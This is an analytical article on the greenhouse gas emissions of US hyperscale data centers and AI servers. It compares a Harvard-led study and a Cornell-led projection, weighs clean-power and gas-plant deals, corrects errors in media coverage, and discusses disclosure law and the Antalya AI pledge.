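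Running at half capacity and emitting 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, 57 GW of gas plants would still release about 110 million metric tons a year, more than four times the study's estimate. The historical rate is only a rough guide, because today's buyers have far more money than most earlier developers but face a worse turbine shortage. A single project in Pecos County, Texas, has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to The Texas Tribune. That is more than the study's estimate for all 403 facilities, even if the permit uses short tons.

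### The clean power under contract

The same companies are also paying for clean power, but some of it comes from existing plants, and most of the new nuclear and geothermal capacity will come online later than the gas plants. The table lists some of the main deals other than ordinary wind and solar contracts.

| Buyer or project | Source | Capacity (GW) | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, with Vistra | Nuclear | 2.1 | Mostly output from existing reactors |
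| Meta, with Oklo | Nuclear | 1.2 | New reactors, possibly from about 2030 |
| Microsoft, with Constellation | Nuclear | 0.8 | Restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island |
| Google, with NextEra | Nuclear | 0.6 | Restart of a reactor in Iowa |
| Google, with Fervo | Geothermal | 0.1 | New plant in Nevada |
| Oracle data center in Michigan | Batteries | 1.4 | Storage, but no generation |
| Project Jupiter | Renewables | 1.0 | Half by 2028 and half by 2032 |

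A gigawatt of nuclear capacity generates about 8 TWh a year and a gigawatt of solar about 2 TWh, while a battery only stores power from other plants. The two restarts and the Oklo reactors would together generate about 21 TWh a year. The 16.9 GW of gas under construction for data centers would generate about 74 TWh a year at half capacity.

Wind and solar contracts are much bigger than the deals in the table. Microsoft's renewable contracts and on-site generation covered 34.5 TWh in fiscal 2025, about as much as 8 GW of gas plants would generate at half their capacity. Solar farms and batteries also lead the additions to the US grid in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), although tech companies are responsible for only some of them. But a solar contract on another grid doesn't stop an on-site gas turbine from running, and Thomas found that developers who promise both almost always build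 the gas first.

### The Cornell-led projection for AI servers

Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, projected that AI servers in the United States would cause emissions averaging 24 to 44 million metric tons of CO2 equivalent a year from 2024 to 2030. The middle scenario totals 187.5 million metric tons over the seven years, or 26.8 million a year. Emissions rise over the period, so the 2030 level would be higher than the average.

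Xiao and colleagues, a Cornell-led team, based their emissions estimate on chips instead of buildings. Nearly all top-end AI chips go through an advanced packaging process controlled by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so its capacity limits how many AI servers anyone can build. The team forecast that capacity, converted it into servers, and assumed that 53% of them would go to the United States. Changing that share to 30% lowers the estimated emissions by 43%, and changing it to 70% raises them by 32%.

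They then estimated how much power each server would use:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

The team set idle power at 23% of a server's rated power and maximum power at 88%. Servers that train models run at 72% utilization, and servers that answer users' requests run at 25%. With 30% of computing capacity used for training, the average server draws about 48% of its rated power. They added electricity for cooling and placed the servers in the states where big AI companies already have data centers.

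The assumptions about the future grid are the least convincing part. The middle scenario puts emissions at 26.8 million metric tons a year from 174 TWh, or 154 grams per kilowatt-hour, about half the Harvard-led study's 314. At that higher rate, the same electricity would produce about 55 million metric tons a year. The grid model, like the Princeton one, includes Inflation Reduction Act subsidies that Congress has since cut back. Xiao and colleagues tested a case with expensive renewables, but it raised emissions by only 20%.

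The projection also treats CO2 released at the data centers as negligible. That was reasonable when on-site generation meant backup diesel generators, but it isn't for sites like Southaven.

The projection's 26.8 million is close to the Harvard-led study's 25.7 million only by coincidence, because the projection covers only top-end AI servers, in any building, over seven mostly future years. Some of those servers are in the study's 403 facilities, so adding the two totals would count some emissions twice.

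## Whether the findings undercut the idea of green AI

A week after the Harvard-led study came out, the technology site TechRadar ran an article about it by Udinmwen titled "So much for green AI". Whether the study supports that title depends on what "green AI" means. The phrase could describe computing that uses little energy, computing whose owner buys enough clean power to match the energy it uses, or computing that adds no emissions. The Harvard-led team measured none of these directly, but their results are relevant to all three.

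### Computing that uses little energy

In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used the term "Green AI" for research that judges a model by both its accuracy and how much computing it needs. An AI system is green in this sense if it does a lot of work with little electricity.

Measuring efficiency requires knowing both how much electricity the data centers used and how much computing they did. The Harvard-led team estimated only the electricity, for whole buildings that also do ordinary cloud computing. Their central figure is about 3.6 times the 2018 estimate, but outsiders don't know how much more computing the buildings did. If each task came to need half as much electricity and companies ran seven times as many tasks, the total would be 3.5 times as high. So the growth is compatible with big gains in efficiency, though any such gains didn't stop the total from rising.

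Only the companies can supply the missing number. Heatmap, a climate news site, quotes a Google representative as saying that precise figures for AI's energy use require "highly advanced measurement infrastructure" that not every company has. For its own study, Google had to measure electricity at the power supplies of individual machines. This difficulty reasonably explains why figures on particular AI tasks are scarce, but not why companies rarely publish totals for whole buildings, since a utility has to meter a building's electricity to bill for it.

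### Computing matched by clean purchases

When Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft claim 100% renewable energy, they mean that they buy certificates for every megawatt-hour they use. The study can neither confirm nor refute these claims, because a location-based total is the same whether a data center's owner buys certificates for all of its electricity or none. Detecting a false claim would require the owner's certificate records and meter readings.

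Udinmwen also writes in the title that the Harvard report "exposes the fossil fuel reality" behind the AI boom. That is too strong, at least for the biggest companies, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already publish their location-based totals (about 55 million metric tons combined), though Amazon's is in a footnote.

Critics still have good reasons to find the study damaging. Many people who read "100% renewable" will assume the servers run on wind and solar power, and the 54% fossil share corrects that assumption. A location-based total also rises as a company uses more power on the same grid, however many certificates it buys, so it shows growth that a market-based total can hide.

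Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found that the choice of measure matters less than companies might hope. A handful of data center owners reduced their emissions on some measures, but none clearly reduced them on every plausible measure. Six hyperscale companies reported 171 million tons of emissions in their latest year, 30 million more than the year before. This total is much larger than the 55 million above, probably because it includes Scope 3 emissions from sources such as construction and server manufacturing.

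*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that about 2,800 US data centers used roughly 250 TWh in 2025. It also estimates that air pollution and greenhouse gases from the power plants supplying them caused about $25 billion in damage, or $100 per megawatt-hour. At that average, the 36-megawatt facility would cause about $18 million in damage a year, while its owner could report zero market-based emissions by spending around $550,000 on certificates at $3 each. The $100 figure is a national average and depends heavily on the damage assigned to each ton of CO2, but the large gap between the damage and the price of the certificates explains much of the anger at cheap certificates.

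The findings are a reason not to treat the 100% renewable-energy claims as statements about emissions, but they do not make the claims false. This criticism differs from the one in TechRadar's title.

### Computing that adds no emissions

Many people probably take "green AI" to mean AI that adds no emissions, which is the hardest of the three to achieve. Whether AI meets that standard depends on its marginal emissions, which the study's figure of 25.7 million metric tons doesn't measure.

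The better evidence on this comes from the power plants companies are paying for now. Atkin (2026), in *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*, cites Microsoft's deal with Chevron for a large gas plant in Texas and Amazon's plan for what would be the largest fossil fuel power plant ever built in the United States. Feldscher (2026), in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, warns that AI data centers under construction could lead to hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years. Harvard's public health school published that warning 11 days before the hyperscale study appeared.

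The Wired article that Slashdot excerpts cites a higher figure. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that on-site power could raise total US emissions by 10% if developers build every proposed project. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If every project gets built, about 100 gigawatts of US gas plants running nonstop at 500 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour would emit roughly 450 million metric tons a year, compared with about 4.7 billion for the whole country. If a third of that capacity gets built and runs half the time, the increase is closer to 1.6%, or about 75 million metric tons a year, which is still almost three times the study's figure.

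The industry as a whole seems unlikely to meet this standard while it builds so much gas-fired power. A single data center might, if its owner paid for a new geothermal plant that nobody else would have built. Fengqi You, who leads the Cornell lab behind the projection for AI servers, made a point similar to Borenstein and McDermott's, saying that AI's footprint "is not fixed", because it depends on where companies build data centers, how efficiently they run them and how they supply the power.

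### Is the estimate a massive undercount?

Emily Atkin's newsletter, Heated, by contrast, called the study a great start but "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount", because the researchers had to leave out 272 possible sites. Atkin blamed Congress and state governments for letting tech companies reveal so little.

The argument is right about the direction and cause of the error, but the size of the error depends on what the study is assumed to have counted.

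| What the total should cover | Rough emissions (million metric tons) | Compared with the study |
|---|---|---|
| The 403 facilities | 25.7 | Same |
| All US hyperscale sites, from the International Energy Agency's electricity estimate | 38 | 1.5 times |
| All 675 sites on the original list, if the missing ones are of average size | 43 | 1.7 times |
| US data centers of every kind in 2025, at 250 TWh | 79 | 3.1 times |

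All four rows use the study's carbon intensity of 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, so their accuracy depends on that figure and the electricity estimates. "Massive" is a fair description of the last row, but the study was not designed to cover every kind of data center. For hyperscale facilities, an undercount of a third or more is still serious. The study is also becoming outdated. Guidi told Wired that some planned campuses are substantially larger than the typical facility in the dataset.

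A bigger total wouldn't make AI less green by every measure, though. Counting the missing buildings would barely change the fossil share, and it wouldn't affect whether any company had matched its electricity use with renewable-energy purchases.

Several outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that the study's conclusions were realistic, and that modeling was reasonable because companies aren't open about their power use.

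### The reply that AI will pay the carbon back

The most direct industry reply came from Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group. Max told Borenstein and McDermott that AI would solve data centers' energy problems and lead to unknown advances that would help with climate change. Max respected the concerns about energy and water, but thought "the fears may be overblown". Max did not dispute the study's numbers in this reply, but in effect argued that AI's benefits would justify the emissions.

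Former US vice president Al Gore made a more specific version of the argument, citing work by the economist Nicholas Stern that predicted AI would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6% to 9% by 2030 through more efficient use of materials and energy. Gore agreed that data centers must run on carbon-free energy, but was less worried than others about AI's emissions. If the prediction refers to global emissions, which are above 50 billion metric tons a year, the saving would be at least 3 billion tons, more than 100 times what the Harvard-led team attributed to the 403 facilities.

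If the forecast is right, the savings would easily outweigh the emissions from running the data centers. But 2030 is close, and the forecast depends on factories, utilities and governments around the world acting on AI's findings, while the data center emissions have already happened. It also isn't clear how much of the saving would need hyperscale AI, since software that tunes a factory or forecasts wind power can be fairly small. AI can also raise emissions outside the data center, an effect examined in a study that Atkin's August article covers. A forecast that counts only the helpful uses will be too optimistic.

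Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now." He is right about anyone who uses the forecast as a reason not to clean up the power supply, but Gore wasn't doing that. AI could help cut emissions just as well if it ran on clean power.

A more modest proposal is to reuse the servers' waste heat, which data centers normally vent. Borenstein and McDermott report an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers could heat around 10% of European homes by 2030, if heating networks made full use of their output. A home gas boiler emits about 200 grams of CO2 for each kilowatt-hour of heat it delivers. If the 36-megawatt facility's 183 GWh of heat replaced gas boilers all year round, it would avoid at most about 37,000 metric tons, compared with location-based emissions of 59,000. The real reduction would be far smaller,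 because homes need little heat in summer and most US data centers have no heating network nearby.

### Errors in the coverage

Most of the stories got the study's main figures right. The mistakes were usually in the comparisons, and some of them matter for the argument about green AI.

Coal's 15% is its share of the average mix, but Udinmwen's summary gives it as coal's share "of the surge". Coal's share of the growth was probably lower. Coal generated about 27% of US electricity in 2018, so it would have supplied about 6 of the 22.85 TWh that hyperscale facilities used that year. The new study puts coal's contribution at about 12 TWh. The increase of 6 TWh is roughly 10% of the 59 TWh of total growth. This estimate still uses average mixes, not the output of the plants that ramped up to meet the new demand.

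Kobie (2026), in the IT Pro article *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, confused CO2 emissions with energy use. The researchers found that the facilities emit nearly the same amount of CO2 as Denmark. The headline is true only of electricity. The facilities use 82 TWh, more than twice Denmark's electricity consumption, but Denmark's total energy use is roughly double theirs because it also burns fuel for cars, heating and industry. Kobie also gives the electricity range in terawatts instead of terawatt-hours.

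Kobie opens by saying that hyperscale data centers emit three times as much as researchers previously estimated, which suggests the old estimate was wrong, but that estimate was for 2018. The Wired excerpt puts emissions at three times their level before the AI boom. That is the right kind of comparison, but the number is a little high, since the central figure is 2.4 times the 2018 estimate. Sustainability Online's *Electricity consumption of hyperscale data centres rivals that of some US states* (2026) correctly gives "two to three times".

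Reporters also disagreed about whether the study period came before or during the AI boom. Borenstein and McDermott write that the year ended before the boom "really got going", while Wired treats it as part of the boom. Both descriptions are defensible, because AI use was growing fast by 2024 but much of the construction came later.

Several outlets treated the 403 facilities as the whole industry. A National Geographic caption says the estimate covers "all" US hyperscale data centers. Young's (2026) Latitude Media article, *Study: Hyperscale data centers now use nearly as much power as Michigan*, is careful in its comparison with Michigan, but its summary attributes the emissions to "the sector". Kobie warns against this, noting that the United States has around 5,000 data centers.

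According to the summary of Truthdig's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* (2026), a copy of the Grist article, hyperscale facilities account for nearly 25% of the electricity sold in Oregon. The facilities in the study account for 18.6%. The higher figure probably comes from the separate estimate for data centers of all sizes.

CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* (2026) uses a better state for comparison, Missouri, whose annual consumption of roughly 80 TWh almost exactly matches the central estimate.

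In their Associated Press story, Borenstein and McDermott cite the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation, which reported that the biggest tech companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. The figure deserves more suspicion than they gave it, because a rise that large in three years seems unlikely for the whole group. Microsoft's use took five years to rise by about 240%, and Google's took six years to rise by 250%. The advocacy group may have meant that consumption reached 240% of its 2022 level, which would be a rise of 140%.

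After the Cornell-led projection for AI servers came out in November 2025, a widely shared headline equated the CO2 emissions of planned US data centers with those of 24 million cars. The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* calls that a misreading. The projection was 24 to 44 million metric tons a year, and a typical American car emits about 4.6 tons a year, so the correct comparison is with 5 to 10 million cars. The headline writer may have mistaken tons for cars.

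### What US law makes data centers disclose

As of late 2026, operators and utilities don't have to tell the public how much electricity a particular data center uses. Utilities report their sales to the US Energy Information Administration by broad class of customer, and data centers are mostly counted in the commercial class, along with offices and shops. Large fossil-fuel power plants, by contrast, must report their hourly CO2 emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, so anyone can look up what a coal plant in Ohio emitted on a given night.

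Company-wide disclosure is slightly more advanced. A 2023 California law, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions starting in 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a narrower national rule in 2024, but suspended it before it took effect and stopped defending it in court in 2025. The California law wouldn't have helped the Harvard-led team much, because company-wide totals don't show how much power individual data centers used.

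The European Union requires more disclosure. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each site's energy use to a European database every year, although the public sees only aggregated figures.

After the study came out, the calls for disclosure were mostly general. "We cannot manage environmental impacts effectively without reliable measurements and disclosure," You told Borenstein and McDermott. Atkin argued that the public needs to know how many facilities exist and how much they pollute before it can decide whether AI is worth the harm. The usual objection is that a site's electricity use is a trade secret, because rivals could use it to estimate how much computing capacity a company has. That concern is real, but Microsoft already publishes annual electricity use by location for the data centers it owns, so a big company can evidently tolerate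 disclosure at that level.

### The pledge at the climate talks

On the day the study came out, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge at the COP31 climate talks. The pledge is voluntary and open to countries and companies. According to Borenstein and McDermott, it calls for data centers to use clean power and to be efficient with energy and water. It also calls for operators to reuse or recycle hardware and to assess and share their environmental impacts, and for signatories to support the use of AI against climate change.

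The promise of clean power is the weakest part of the pledge, because "clean power" could mean any of the purchases that companies already make. A company could claim to comply by covering its annual use with certificates from old wind farms or by paying for a new geothermal plant beside its data center. Unless the pledge specifies which purchases count, it will lead to the same dispute as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

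The promise to share environmental impacts could do more, at least in the United States, where the law requires little disclosure. If signatories publish metered electricity and on-site fuel use for each facility, researchers could replace much of the Harvard-led team's modeling with data. A single worldwide total from each company would add almost nothing to what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already report.
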